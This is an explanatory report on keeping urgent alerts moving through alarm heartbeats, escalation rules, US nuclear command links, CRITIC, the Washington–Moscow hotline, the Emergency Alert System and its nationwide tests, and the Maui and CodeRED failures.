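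The sender's own screen is also weak evidence. On 9 August 2026, an employee in Summit County, Utah, drew a circle on a map to define who should receive an evacuation order. The software showed that the order would go to 107 subscribers. The boundary disappeared before the employee pressed "send", but the screen still showed 107, according to KPCW's *Summit County says human mistakes, software issues contributed to misfired evacuation alert* (2026). The order went to thousands of people across Utah and Wyoming. County officials suspect that some distant mobile towers carried the wrong location codes, which would explain why the order spread so far.

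In that case too many people got the message, but the same display could mislead a sender whose alert reached nobody. The figure of 107 was a forecast based on the map, and the program did not update it when the map changed. A count of the phones that returned a receipt would have been much more informative.

### Heartbeats on alarm lines

Replies help only once there is a warning to send. A fire alarm usually has nothing to report, so its silence looks the same whether its line is working or cut. With an intruder alarm, a burglar may also cut the line on purpose.

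Alarm engineers solve this by treating a missing signal as a fault. In a traditional wired circuit, a small current flows all the time. If someone cuts the wire, the current stops and the control panel reports a fault. Over longer distances, the alarm equipment sends regular signals, called heartbeats, to a monitoring station. The station has to check for missing heartbeats because a transmitter that has stopped working can't report the failure.

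The checking interval determines how long a break in a path can stay hidden. A monthly check leaves a break hidden for about fifteen days on average. An hourly check cuts this to half an hour.

With two paths, the company can check each less often. Suppose two independent paths each break once a year, and the station checks them weekly. Each will be broken without anyone knowing for about three and a half days a year, or 1% of the time. Both will be broken at once about 0.01% of the time, or less than an hour a year, which is not much worse than a single path with hourly checks.

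NFPA 72, the US fire alarm code, and EN 50136, the European standard for sending alarms to a monitoring station, both require regular checks and distinguish between single and dual paths. The distinction matters partly because a break in a single path leaves the building with no connection, so finding it is urgent. With two paths, alarms can still get through on the other one, but the station needs to check each path separately. If it checks only that some signal is arriving, one path can fail unnoticed, leaving the building dependent on the other. A second path also helps less if one event can break both. If a digger cuts both lines, for example, a building whose lines are checked weekly could be without a connection for days.

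A heartbeat also tests only the part of the path it travels. An hourly signal from a transmitter in the gas company's pressure station would show that the line to the control room works, but not that the methane sensor is accurate or that the controller is at her desk. Similarly, a regular check of the connection between Rave and FEMA could have succeeded every hour in August while the program was failing to pass on an EAS selection. To find that kind of fault, somebody has to send a test message through the same screen that staff use in an emergency and look for it on a receiver at the far end.

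### How long to wait before trying someone else

If the path works but nobody replies, the controller needs to escalate. Suppose she can call three officers, each of whom independently has an 80% chance of answering within five minutes. An officer who doesn't answer in that time doesn't answer later.

If she calls them in turn, there is a 20% chance that nobody has answered after five minutes. That chance falls to 20% of 20%, or 4%, after ten minutes and to 0.8% after fifteen. If she calls all three at once, the chance is 0.8% after five minutes. She could also call two together and then the third.

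| Method | No answer after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 15 minutes | Average number of people called |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 20% | 4% | 0.8% | 1.24 |
| Two, then the third | 4% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 2.04 |
| All three at once | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 3 |

All three methods end with the same chance of failure, so calling everyone at once only saves time. Whether this is worth waking two extra people depends on the danger. If gas could reach the houses within twenty minutes and a crew needs ten minutes to get there, the controller has ten minutes to find an officer. If she calls one person at a time, there is a 4% chance that she will have found nobody by then. If she calls all three at once, she will know after five minutes whether she has failed and still have five minutes to try something else. For a faulty sensor that can wait until morning, calling one person at a time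 is better.

The 0.8% figure assumes that each officer misses calls independently of the others. If a mobile outage cuts off all three phones on one night in fifty, the chance that nobody answers rises to about 2.8%. A fourth officer on the same network would hardly change this, but a radio or landline could. The list should end with a desk staffed all night, so that the controller has someone to call if no officer answers.

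Calling several people at once requires a rule on who takes charge. Otherwise, each officer may assume that one of the others has sent the crew. The simplest rule is that the first to answer takes charge and the controller tells the others to stand down. But the message to stand down can also go missing, which is the two generals problem again. Any officer who has answered therefore needs to act as though he is in charge until he hears otherwise. This will sometimes send two crews to the same street, but that is a much less serious mistake than sending none.

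## How have governments and armed forces kept urgent messages moving?

A gas company's controller can call a duty officer's deputy if the officer doesn't answer, but the US Navy can't count on a reply from a missile submarine on patrol, because replying might give away its position. Military planners also have to expect an enemy to destroy alert paths. Much of what they built is secret, but official histories and overviews describe three systems in useful detail: the network that carries US nuclear orders, a priority system for urgent intelligence called CRITIC, and the hotline between Washington and Moscow.

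### One short order over many routes

The United States keeps nuclear weapons on bombers, on submarines and in missile silos. As Cortino and Murphy (2026) explain in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, the network that connects these weapons to the president must meet two competing requirements: a presidential order must always get through, and nobody must ever be able to launch a weapon without one.

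Orders travel as emergency action messages, which are short coded texts in a fixed format. The crew checks each message against codes it already holds to confirm it is genuine without asking anyone. The text is short enough for even the slowest route to carry. Anyone with a shortwave radio can hear Air Force stations read out and repeat such strings, which are often about thirty characters long. Outsiders can't tell which are tests, so the tests presumably use the same format and procedure as real orders.

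The network also has a default for lost messages. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1988), no weapon may be used without a positive command, so nobody launches if no order arrives. The same rule keeps the gas valve shut until the crew leader reports. This default prevents a broken radio from starting a war, but it also means that an enemy who blocks the orders can prevent retaliation. The Pentagon therefore has a strong reason to pay for many routes.

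CSIS's *Resilient Communications for Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* describes a mix of copper and fibre-optic cables, several kinds of radio, and relays on aircraft and satellites. No single radio band would be enough, because some are easier to jam, some work badly after a nuclear explosion, and some carry much more data than others (Larsen, 2019, *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*). The table compares the main routes.

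| Route | What it can survive | What it gives up | Can the receiver reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land lines | Jamming and disturbances in the upper atmosphere | Cables and exchanges are fixed targets, and they can't reach an aircraft in flight or a submarine at sea | Yes |
| High-frequency radio | The loss of satellites and of every cable between the two ends | Capacity is low, reception varies with the time of day, and a nuclear explosion can black it out for hours | Yes, but the reply may reveal the receiver's position |
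| Satellites | The loss of ground routes and, on hardened military satellites, a good deal of jamming | An enemy can attack the satellites or their ground terminals, and a submarine has to raise an antenna to use them | Yes, with some risk of detection |
| Very-low-frequency radio | A disturbed atmosphere and ten metres or more of seawater | It carries only text, at about the speed of a teleprinter, from enormous fixed antennas | No |
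| Relay aircraft | The destruction of ground stations | There are few of them, they have to land eventually, and their link to submarines is as slow as any other very-low-frequency link | Not from a submerged submarine |

High-frequency radio travels thousands of kilometres by bouncing off a layer of charged particles high in the atmosphere, so anything that disturbs this layer also disturbs the signal. Very-low-frequency waves are less affected by such disturbances and penetrate some distance into the sea, but transmitting them requires antennas kilometres in size. A relay aircraft trails a wire several kilometres long to serve as the antenna.

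The sending end has backups too. Cortino and Murphy list a command centre in the Pentagon, another in Omaha, and flying command posts for use if the ground centres are gone. In the 1960s, the Air Force added a last resort, a missile that would carry a transmitter and broadcast launch orders from the sky. It needed no working cable or ground antenna between the launch site and the forces, so it shared very little with the routes it backed up.

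But no single crew can use every route on the chart. Larsen points out that size and weight limits restrict how many kinds of receiver a bomber or submarine can carry, and that water rules out some routes for submarines altogether. A planner therefore has to count paths separately for each recipient. The planner also has to allow for routes that merge along the way, as the supposedly separate lines to Omaha did in 1961.

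According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), the system that assesses whether an attack is under way takes warning data from two independent sources that use different physical principles, such as radar and infrared satellites. If one kind of sensor is faulty, the other may expose the fault.

Nobody knows how well all this would work in a nuclear war. GAO (1979), the audit office of the US Congress, reported that the Navy could communicate with its missile submarines nearly 100% of the time in peacetime through a network of fixed land stations, which an enemy could have attacked at the start of a war. The relay aircraft were the link most likely to survive, but GAO found problems with them that needed attention. The near-100% figure therefore mostly reflected the peacetime performance of the land stations rather than the reliability of the aircraft. More recently,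 Cortino and Murphy note that experts still frequently question whether links built to survive an attack would do so.

### Repeating a message to someone who can't answer

A submarine is safe mainly because its enemies don't know where it is. If it transmits, an enemy with direction-finding equipment may be able to locate it. It also can't reply over very-low-frequency radio, because it has no room for the transmitting antenna. Shore stations therefore send the message repeatedly without waiting for an acknowledgement.

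A shore station has to keep repeating a message for as long as the receiver's longest gap in listening. Suppose a submarine crew listens for ten minutes every eight hours. If the station repeats a message for only half an hour, the crew will miss it more than nine times out of ten, however many repeats fit into that time. To be sure of reaching the crew, the station has to continue for eight hours. US missile submarines on patrol try to listen continuously, which avoids the wait for the next listening period, but other submarines come up for messages at intervals.

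In one-way broadcasting, the receiver rather than the sender has to notice a failure. If messages carry serial numbers, a crew that has received 41 and 43 knows that it missed 42 and can wait for the repeat. If the shore station transmits all the time, with filler when it has no orders to send, a crew that suddenly hears nothing knows that something is wrong with its receiver, the transmitter or its home country. It can then try another route, at least for listening.

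Staff on shore learn much less. They can compare their log with the crew's when the submarine returns to port, which helps improve the system. But by then the messages may be weeks old, and it is too late to act on a missed order. The arrangement works because the crew already has instructions for each message it might receive and for what to do if it hears nothing.

For years, the Navy also ran extremely-low-frequency transmitters. Their signals reached submarines at much greater depths but took minutes to convey a few letters, so the Navy used them to tell crews to come up and listen to a faster channel. GAO asked in 1979 whether the Navy needed the system, and according to CSIS, the Navy shut the transmitters down in 2004.

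### What the current modernisation changes

The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that sustaining and modernising the nuclear command network would cost $154 billion over ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service. Most of the hardware projects replace a link with a newer one of the same type. The Space Force is developing successors to its current hardened satellites, the first of which went into orbit in 2010, and the Air Force is replacing its flying command centre, a converted Boeing 747 from the 1970s.

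The E-6B relay aircraft passes orders to submarines and can launch land-based missiles if their control centres are lost. Its successor, the E-130J, will only pass orders to submarines. In August 2025 the Pentagon was still studying what would take over the missile-launch job. Cortino and Murphy expect the E-130J to replace the E-6B in the late 2020s, but the Congressional Research Service says the Navy is upgrading the E-6B to fly until fiscal year 2038, so the two may well overlap for years. Separating the jobs could improve redundancy, because a fault that grounds the E-6B fleet now affects both.

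A less visible change could have the opposite effect. The old network grew piece by piece. In its early years, the Air Force and the Navy built incompatible systems that could reach only their own forces, and Larsen calls the result a "spaghetti bowl". He counted up to 160 component systems, while later overviews list about 250. Strategic Command, now responsible for the network, wants a simpler one. Modernised links also rely increasingly on internet-like networks and digital services, and Cortino and Murphy question whether these have been proven in every kind of damaged environment.

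Incompatible systems are expensive and awkward, but they are unlikely to share a software fault. If the new links all run on common software, a single bug could affect routes that use completely different cables, satellites and antennas. Whether this will happen depends on designs that are mostly secret. Any project to unify several backup systems could carry the same risk.

### How CRITIC cleared the line

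In the 1950s, the US government had trouble getting warnings to the president. The day after Israel attacked Egypt on 29 October 1956, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, issued an alert that took seven hours to leave its building, according to NSA's *Did Anyone Tell the President?*. A year later, President Eisenhower learned of the launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, 24 hours after it happened.

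Officials studied how intelligence reports had travelled during a crisis between Turkey and Syria in the autumn of 1957 and found that many critical items had been handled as routine. A committee proposed that such items should reach the president within ten minutes of somebody recognising their importance. No existing communications system could do this. In 1953, even the most critical intercepts had taken at least five or six hours to handle.

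The new procedures, called CRITIC, came into force on 21 July 1958. A message moved in roughly these steps:

1. A reporter in the field compared the news with a list of categories and, if it matched, put the word CRITIC at the front of the message.
2. Operators sent it ahead of other traffic by the fastest route available.
3. In Washington, it went to all the main intelligence agencies and two Air Force commands at the same time.
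4. Intelligence staff evaluated it before passing it to the White House.

Over the next three years, NSA's engineers automated the relay of CRITIC messages, which operators at many stations had done by tearing off punched paper tape and carrying it from one machine to the next. The engineers' device, called a shunt box, detected a unique combination of letters and opened the circuit all the way to Washington. No other message could use that path until the CRITIC had passed. The Army, Navy and Air Force ran relay centres abroad and in Hawaii and Alaska, with NSA's headquarters at Fort Meade as the hub.

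By 1979, any US official could start a CRITIC message and send it to NSA by any suitably secure means, according to CIA's *Handling of Critical (CRITIC) Information* (1979). But only NSA could distribute it to everyone on the list. Officials could therefore raise the alarm easily, without knowing who should receive it, but every message depended on one hub.

### What the famous figure measures

The best evidence that CRITIC worked comes from Tidwell's *Notes on the Critic System*, a once-secret account that the CIA released in 1994. During the Turkish-Syrian crisis, messages of the kind CRITIC later handled took an average of nine and a half hours to get from the field reporter to intelligence staff in Washington. The average fell to about an hour and a half within CRITIC's first few months, and to an hour or less by the end of its first year. Few messages met the ten-minute target, although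 tests had shown that it was possible.

These times don't include the last step to the White House. Tidwell says critical items often took more than 24 hours to get there before the reform, but he gives no comparable figure for afterwards. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests CRITIC as a model for AI emergencies in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, but she describes the nine and a half hours as delivery to the White House. She also dates the system to 1959 rather than Tidwell's July 1958, perhaps because a Defense Department directive gave NSA operational control in March 1959.

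About eight of the eight and a half hours saved came in the first few months, before NSA had its new relay network. So most of the gain probably came from the label, the priority rule and the fixed list of recipients, all of which cost very little. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier average comes from a study of one crisis, whose critical messages were picked out afterwards. Faster encryption machines, which NSA had introduced in 1957, might also explain some of the improvement. Still, these factors seem unlikely to explain a sixfold difference.

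Tidwell also reports that field staff still slowed messages down by writing too much. One message ran to 3,000 groups of characters, each roughly the length of a word. Transmission alone would have taken 30 to 50 minutes on the equipment of the time, which sent 60 or 100 words a minute. Tidwell recommended sending several short messages as the situation developed. A contents list in the CIA's *Proposed Handbook of SOPs for Reporting of Critical Information* (1975) includes separate message types for follow-ups, summaries, queries and cancellations, so a reporter didn't need to wait for the full story before sending the first message.

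Some senders also added names to the automatic list of recipients. One reporter addressed a CRITIC message to General Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Someone had to wake him at night, and the proper recipients couldn't receive the message until he authorised its release.

Other delays were outside the government's control. In many countries, US officials had to use commercial or state-run telegraph services, which did not recognise American priority labels. The CRITIC prefix gave a message priority only on networks whose operators had agreed to honour it.

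A fast path for messages in one direction doesn't guarantee one in the other. By June 1967, the United States had nine years of practice in rushing intelligence to Washington, but orders from Washington to a ship could still arrive late or not at all. That month, during the Six-Day War, commanders used the Pentagon's worldwide communications system to send messages moving the American intelligence ship USS Liberty away from the coast. Israeli forces attacked the ship on 8 June and killed 34 of its crew. According to an NSA history, congressional investigators later studied the delayed and undelivered withdrawal messages. NSA's *Remember the Liberty* reprints a subcommittee's findings on five warnings sent to the ship.

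### The Washington–Moscow hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between the American and Soviet leaders could take hours to pass through embassies, telegraph offices and translators. On 20 June 1963 the two governments agreed to build a direct link. It connected teleprinters and, as Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* (2013) points out, had no red telephone. The leaders communicated in writing partly because speech is easier to misinterpret.

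The *MoU on Establishment of US-USSR Comm Link* (1963) specified a telegraph cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. If the cable failed, operators were to use a radio circuit through Tangier in Morocco. Each government was responsible for keeping the link working continuously on its own territory and for delivering messages promptly to its leader. The agreement therefore covered delivery within each capital, which plans for alert paths often leave out.

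The cable joined five legs end to end, so it worked only if all five worked. As a hypothetical example, if each leg were out of order 1% of the time, independently of the others, the whole cable would be out 4.9% of the time. Adding a radio circuit that was out 10% of the time would reduce the chance of losing both to about 0.5%. In practice, a bulldozer operator once cut the cable near Copenhagen, and a Finnish farmer dug it up, an accident that the Crypto Museum also recounts. The radio circuit crossed neither site, so it was not exposed to these accidents.

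The Moscow Times (2013) reports that the first message, sent on 30 August 1963, was "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog's back 1234567890". It contains every letter and digit, so a garbled character would show which part of the equipment was faulty. By most accounts, operators have since exchanged test messages around the clock, usually every hour. The tests reveal breaks in the link. They also keep the operators in practice, which is probably just as important because leaders may not use the link for years.

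In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to add two satellite circuits to their original circuits. Under the *Annex to the Agreement Between the United States of America* and the Soviet Union, the United States would supply one through Intelsat, an international commercial system, and the Soviet Union would supply the other through its own Molniya satellites. Neither government had to rely only on the other's equipment. The annex also kept the original circuits in service until both sides agreed that they no longer needed them.

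The US-Soviet hotline's satellite circuits did not become operational until January 1978, according to FAS's *Hotline*. The two governments then closed the radio circuit but kept the cable, previously the primary path, as the backup. The *Agreement to Expand US-USSR Comm Link* (1984) added fax machines so the leaders could send maps and drawings. By 2013, the link used satellites and fibre-optic cable.

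### What a civil organisation can copy

The cheapest features of these systems seem to transfer best. The gas company and the fire service could agree on a one-page form for urgent alerts, a standard way to cancel them, and a code word that makes the switchboard put a call straight through to the duty officer. They could also ring each other at the start of every shift. When the company buys a new alert system, it can keep the old one running until the new one has proved reliable, as the two governments did with the hotline.

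The fixed list of recipients is also easy to copy. Somebody can make the list in advance and put it behind a single button, so the controller doesn't have to decide at 2:10 a.m. whether the ambulance service and the electricity company need to know about the leak. If the button depends on one server, though, that server is a hub like Fort Meade, and the controller's company needs another way to reach everyone on the list.

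Priority is harder for civilian organisations to copy. The Pentagon could reserve circuits and make the armed forces recognise a label, but when a gas company marks an email as urgent, the mail provider has no obligation to deliver it first. The label also works only while people use it sparingly. CRITIC had a list of categories, a committee that kept refining it, and users who could be trained. If a civil intake point accepts messages from anybody, many senders will sincerely believe that their own message is urgent. Someone then has to sort the messages, which takes time that the label was supposed to save.

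Repeated one-way broadcasts also depend on recipients being ready to receive them. A submarine crew expects orders, listens for them and knows what each one means, but a householder may be asleep with the radio off. Repeating a radio announcement ten times is unlikely to help her, whereas a device that wakes her might need to sound only once.

Money explains some of the difference. Spread evenly over ten years, the nuclear network's $154 billion comes to more than $15 billion a year, for a system with few senders and a known set of receivers. No gas company will keep an aircraft ready in case its telephones fail, but it can apply the same reasoning and make sure that one fallback doesn't depend on the control room.

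Limiting who can send messages may be the most valuable advantage of these systems. The hotline had one terminal at each end, and each side knew who was on the other. Nuclear crews receive their codes in advance, so they can verify the source of a thirty-character message. A fire service can keep a list of codes for the gas company, the water company and a few dozen other regular senders. It can't do this for every passer-by who smells gas, so an officer still has to ask those callers for the street.

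## How do public warnings get through when a network is down?

A flood or fire can cut off people's power and phone service before the warning goes out. The United States therefore keeps two routes for a message from the president to the whole country, one over the internet and one from radio station to radio station. FEMA, the federal emergency agency, would send the message over both at once.

No president has ever sent a national alert outside a test, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Alerts* (2025). The evidence on how the national routes perform therefore comes from tests, though local officials use parts of the same system in real fires and storms.

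### From station to station

The radio route is the older of the two. In the 1950s, defence agencies telephoned a few key stations, each of which notified four others, and so on. It took about twenty minutes to get the message through and clear the airwaves.

Today the chain starts at 77 "primary entry point" stations. FEMA has a secure telephone line to each and keeps backup communications equipment and generators there. These stations reach more than 90% of the population directly, so most people with a battery radio could hear the message even if every other broadcaster were off the air.

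The remaining stations receive the alert from other stations' broadcasts. Each has a receiver tuned to other stations and a decoder that recognises the coded tones at the start of an alert and interrupts the programme. Engineers call this a daisy chain. It works without the internet, but a fault at one station can cut off all the stations tuned to it.

Suppose a message has to cross three links to reach a small-town station, and each link works 97% of the time. The message will fail to arrive about 9% of the time. If the station also listens to a second chain that is just as reliable and completely separate, the failure rate falls to about 0.8%. But if both chains start at the same entry-point station, the failure rate is about 3.3%, almost all of it from the shared first link.

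### Alabama's single entry point

Alabama had this problem because it has only one entry-point station. *Creating a Redundant EAS System* (Wilkins, 2022) describes how the state committee Wilkins chairs dealt with it. The committee told the state's two relay networks to monitor two more sources of national alerts, a channel from National Public Radio and one from the satellite broadcaster SiriusXM. It also began fitting satellite receivers at major relay stations in all nine alert zones. The committee aimed to give every broadcaster access to three sources.

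A satellite signal doesn't use the same towers and cables as a local radio signal, so a tornado that destroys the entry-point station would probably leave the satellite source working. But the Congressional Research Service counts SiriusXM and NPR's distribution network among FEMA's own entry points, so a fault at FEMA could cut off all three sources.

The committee had already built a separate satellite network for state and local alerts, partly because sound deteriorates as one station copies it from another. The network has receivers at 44 major relay stations. State agencies can use its web portal to send an alert by satellite, through the internet gateway, to phones, or by a combination of these.

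Alabama also checks whether the alerts arrive. A server monitors 160 alert units around the state, and if one misses a required test, the committee writes to the station's engineer. This catches broken receivers that stations may not have noticed.

In June 2026, SiriusXM's satellite channel stopped carrying FEMA's weekly test, although monthly tests continued, according to The Broadcasters' Desktop Resource's *Latest EAS News* (2026). A station that relied on the weekly tests to check its satellite path could now miss a break for up to a month instead of a week.

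### The internet gateway

The other route runs through IPAWS, the federal alert gateway. Equipment at each radio and television station monitors the IPAWS feed, downloads the alert and puts it on air. Every station can get the original directly, so the sound doesn't degrade through repeated copying. The digital format can also carry text in several languages.

However, the format limits audio to two minutes and text to 360 characters, whereas the president could speak for as long as he liked over the radio chain. For certain alerts, a station that receives the radio version first must check for a digital version and use it if one exists.

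The gateway depends on the internet and on digital certificates, which let a station's equipment check that an alert is genuine. IPAWS keeps the public keys for all the officials who send alerts through it, according to the Federal Register's *Wireless Emergency Alerts; the Emergency Alert System* (2026). This makes authentication much simpler, but it also means that all digital alerts share one component.

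On a Monday in January 2026, FEMA sent its weekly test with an expired certificate. Equipment that followed the rules should have flagged the message as expired, even at stations with a good internet connection. FEMA replaced the certificate and asked stations to treat the episode as a test of their security. If a real alert had gone out with the expired certificate, correctly configured equipment might have rejected it. The radio chain doesn't use these certificates, so the fault would not have affected that fallback.

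Certificates can also fail at the receiving end. When FEMA changed its certificate in April 2024, stations had to install the new one to keep receiving FEMA's tests and alerts. A station that forgot might have noticed only that the weekly tests had stopped.

### Phones, weather radios and sirens

Emergency alerts to American phones use cell broadcast, in which a tower transmits one message that every compatible phone in range can pick up. Reaching ten thousand phones takes no more capacity than reaching one, whereas ordinary text messages go to each phone separately and can back up when a network is busy. The carrier doesn't need anyone's number, so cell broadcast also reaches visitors, who are unlikely to have signed up for a county's alerts.

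Phone alerts all come through the IPAWS gateway. If it is down, the radio chain can still reach broadcasters, but it can't make a phone sound an alarm. Somebody who has a phone but no radio or television can therefore be reached by only one of the country's two national paths.

Weather radio is a separate federal network with more than 1,000 transmitters. It broadcasts continuously, and a special receiver can stay silent until it detects the code for its owner's area. Sirens are simpler. They are loud, and people need no equipment to hear them, but the sound can't convey what is happening or where to go.

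| Path | What it needs | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Radio chain | An entry-point station, the stations that relay it, and a radio or television with power | People with no set switched on |
| Internet gateway to broadcasters | IPAWS, a valid certificate, the station's internet connection, and a radio or television with power | The same people |
| Cell broadcast | IPAWS, a participating carrier, a tower with power and a link to the carrier's network | People whose phones are off, out of range or set to refuse alerts |
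| Weather radio | A transmitter in range and a special receiver | Anyone who hasn't bought a receiver |
| Sirens | Power or a battery, a control link, and an official who decides to sound them | Many people indoors or far away, and deaf people |
| Local sign-up services | The supplier's system, a contact list, and working phones or internet | Visitors and residents who never signed up |

The delivery paths in the first two rows differ only in how the alert reaches the station's transmitter, so they miss the same people. Both reach fewer people because of streaming. The Congressional Research Service cites a figure that 51% of consumers aged 18 to 34 mainly use digital media and streaming services, which don't have to carry the alerts. Members of Congress have proposed a law requiring an AM radio in every new car, partly so that drivers could hear warnings when mobile and internet services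 fail.

Weather radio and ordinary broadcasting aren't fully separate either, because many stations take weather alerts from the weather radio signal. In September 2025, the National Weather Service had trouble with the coded tones that set off both station equipment and some home receivers. It said the fault might affect real warnings and advised people to have several ways of receiving them. The service reported that it had fixed the problem by 15 September.

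### The tests of 2021 and 2023

Nationwide tests show how well an alert reaches broadcasters and whether they pass it on. In August 2021, FEMA sent the test only through the radio chain to see whether the system could work without the internet. In October 2023, it started that year's test through IPAWS, and stations could also pick it up over the air from one another.

The figures below come from the FCC's reports. The 2019 test also did without the internet gateway.

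| Test | Route | Stations and other providers that received it | Those that retransmitted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Radio chain | 82.5% | 79.8% |
| 2021 | Radio chain | 89.3% | 87.1% |
| 2023 | Internet gateway, with relay between stations | 96.6% | 93.6% |

The FCC concluded from the 2021 test that the system would reach "the vast majority of the public" without the internet, as Radio World reported. It attributed the better result in 2023 mainly to the internet gateway, according to the Michigan Association of Broadcasters' *FCC Releases October 2023 National EAS Test Report* (2024). That is plausible, since a station with two ways to receive a message should miss fewer of them. But the share of stations receiving the test had risen almost as much before the route changed, by 6.8 percentage points between 2019 and 2021, compared with 7.3 points between 2021 and 2023. This weakens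 the evidence for the gateway's effect, since better maintenance and more practice might explain much of both increases.

The 2023 result also suggests that the two routes fail together fairly often. If the radio chain still missed 10.7% of stations, as in 2021, and the internet route missed 10%, independent failures would have left only about 1.1% of stations missed by both, but 3.4% were. This is only a rough check, because the 10% is a guess and some stations may not have had both routes available. Still, one obvious part the routes share is the station's own alert equipment, where both end.

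A better national network does little for a station whose decoder doesn't work. The FCC found that 23% of participants in the 2023 test had outdated equipment or software, and that these participants had the lowest rates of receiving and retransmitting the test.

The causes of failure differed somewhat between the two tests. In 2021, stations reported wrong settings, poor audio, trouble at the stations they were monitoring, and inaccurate clocks, according to the Kansas Association of Broadcasters' *National EAS Test Showed Improvement, FCC Says*. Seven entry-point stations had technical problems, many of which involved low audio. Because so many other stations monitor these, low audio at one of them can matter more than a complete breakdown at a small station.

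In the October 2023 test of the Emergency Alert System, performance problems became less common but settings and equipment failures became more common, according to Radio & Television Business Report's *EAS Test Report Released For October 2023 Event*. Internet faults caused relatively few of the difficulties. Of the 18,334 participants counted in Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Report Notes Internet Failures in Emergency Alert Test* (2024), 1,064 reported a complication in receiving the test, and 65 of them blamed the internet. Of the 1,711 who reported trouble retransmitting it, 39 blamed the internet. Two of the 72 national warning stations assessed also had internet problems, one because its provider was down and the other because its connection was very slow.

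These counts come from a quiet Wednesday afternoon, and the internet could cause a far larger share of failures in a hurricane. Even in the 2021 test, which did not use the internet gateway, the stations had their normal electricity and staff.

The national figure of 96.6% also hides local differences. Several US territories did much worse than the states in 2023, according to TV Technology's *Nationwide EAS Test Numbers Improve*.

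The percentages also measure only whether stations retransmitted the alert, not whether anyone heard it. The phone results have a similar limit. FEMA's *National Emergency Alert Test Results* (2023) reports that every participating mobile carrier received the 2023 alert, but a carrier can receive an alert that some of its customers' phones never display.

### The test of November 2026

The next nationwide test took place on 17 November 2026 at 2:20 p.m. Eastern time. FEMA sent it through IPAWS to radio, television, cable and satellite services, but not to phones. A Department of Homeland Security official told CNN that it had gone smoothly. Langan (2026), in *Nationwide EAS Test Runs Without Major Hiccups*, also reported no major technical problems in broadcasters' first accounts.

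No percentages comparable to those from 2023 are available yet. Stations have until 4 January 2027 to file detailed results, according to Legal 500's *Reminder* (2026), and the FCC took more than eight months to publish its analysis of the previous test. The early reports make a large failure unlikely, but they aren't enough to tell a 97% success rate from a 92% one.

On 7 October, before the nationwide test, FEMA sent a test alert meant only for Alaska, but it set off equipment in Nebraska, Michigan, Virginia, Alabama and other states. According to The Broadcasters' Desktop Resource, early analysis suggested that these stations had set their filters to accept alerts for every area. A nationwide test can't reveal this mistake, because the stations are supposed to relay that message. In a real local emergency, a station with this mistake could broadcast an evacuation order to the wrong state.

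### Testing each channel separately

An American station that receives a test alert from one source can report success even if its other sources are not working. The Pacific tsunami warning system tries to avoid this problem in its communication tests by having a designated office in each member country report what it received through each channel. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii sends messages to these offices through several channels, including email, fax and the data network that weather services share.

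Reporting delivery separately for each channel lets a country find out that its fax has failed even if the email arrived within seconds. A single figure for countries reached by any channel would not show this failure. The failure matters because an earthquake may cut the internet connection and leave the fax as the fallback.

The tests cover only the step from the centre to the national office. They leave out the later steps, in which that office alerts local officials and those officials clear the beaches. A tsunami that starts just offshore may arrive before any of this can happen, so people near the coast have to treat strong shaking as the warning.

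### Maui: silent sirens

On 8 August 2023, a wind-driven fire destroyed most of the town of Lahaina on the Hawaiian island of Maui and killed about 100 people. High winds had already brought down power lines, and mobile service failed across much of the area as the fire spread. Officials sent alerts to phones, but many people had no signal, and home televisions and internet routers did not work without electricity.

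Maui also had about 80 outdoor sirens, and officials didn't sound any of them. Herman Andaya, who ran the county's emergency agency, defended the decision at a press conference a week later, the day before he resigned. He said residents associated the sirens with tsunamis and might have run uphill, towards the fire. He also said there were no sirens on the slopes, where the fire was spreading.

His argument has some merit, because a siren doesn't indicate which way to run. People should go uphill in a tsunami, but doing that in this fire could have killed them. But the state described the sirens as a warning system for all hazards, including wildfires, and told people who heard one to look for more information. A siren might also have woken people or led them to go outside, where they could have seen the smoke.

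But people would have had trouble finding more information that afternoon, since the phones and televisions that usually supply it were failing. The sirens were therefore hardest to interpret when they were most needed as a fallback. Police officers drove through the streets and knocked on doors, which was slow but let them tell people where to go.

Phone alerts and home broadcasts were therefore largely unavailable to the people in danger. Sirens were another path, but officials chose not to use them, and buying more wouldn't have changed that choice. Whether every siren in Lahaina would have worked is a separate question, and nobody can say with much confidence how many lives the sound would have saved.

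The county could have settled beforehand what the sirens meant, either by teaching residents a different tone for fires or by fitting sirens that can play a spoken message. It could also have decided in advance when to sound them, so that nobody had to weigh the risk of sending people uphill while the town was burning.

### CodeRED: one supplier for many towns

Many American counties, towns and police departments sent calls, texts and emails to residents through CodeRED, a commercial service. In November 2025, a ransomware attack disabled it. Its owner, Crisis24, permanently closed the damaged platform and moved customers to a new one.

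The attack shut down the same path in many places whose only connection was their supplier. A county in Colorado and a town in Massachusetts could both lose it, even though they wouldn't face the same fire or depend on the same power line or mobile mast. Moving to the new platform didn't restore everything at once. The company rebuilt its contact lists from a backup made at the end of March, so people who had registered since then could be missing. An official might have successfully sent an alert to everyone on the list without realising that the list was more than seven months old.

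The attackers also took personal data, including names, addresses, phone numbers and passwords. This may have made some residents less willing to sign up again, in which case the restored service would reach fewer people than before.

IPAWS and the radio chain kept working throughout, but a county's access to the gateway depended on arrangements it had made beforehand. The gateway requires approved software, and CodeRED could serve as that software. A county that relied on CodeRED for both local alerts and gateway access therefore lost its local contact list and its own access to the national system on the same day. Similarly, during the Hawk Fire, Washoe County tried to reach several channels through one program.

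The gateway was still working, so a county with a second approved program could have sent phone alerts as soon as staff logged in to that program. A county without one had no direct access to the gateway but could have asked the state to send the alerts. The Congressional Research Service notes that smaller jurisdictions may be unable to pay for the software and staff needed to use IPAWS.

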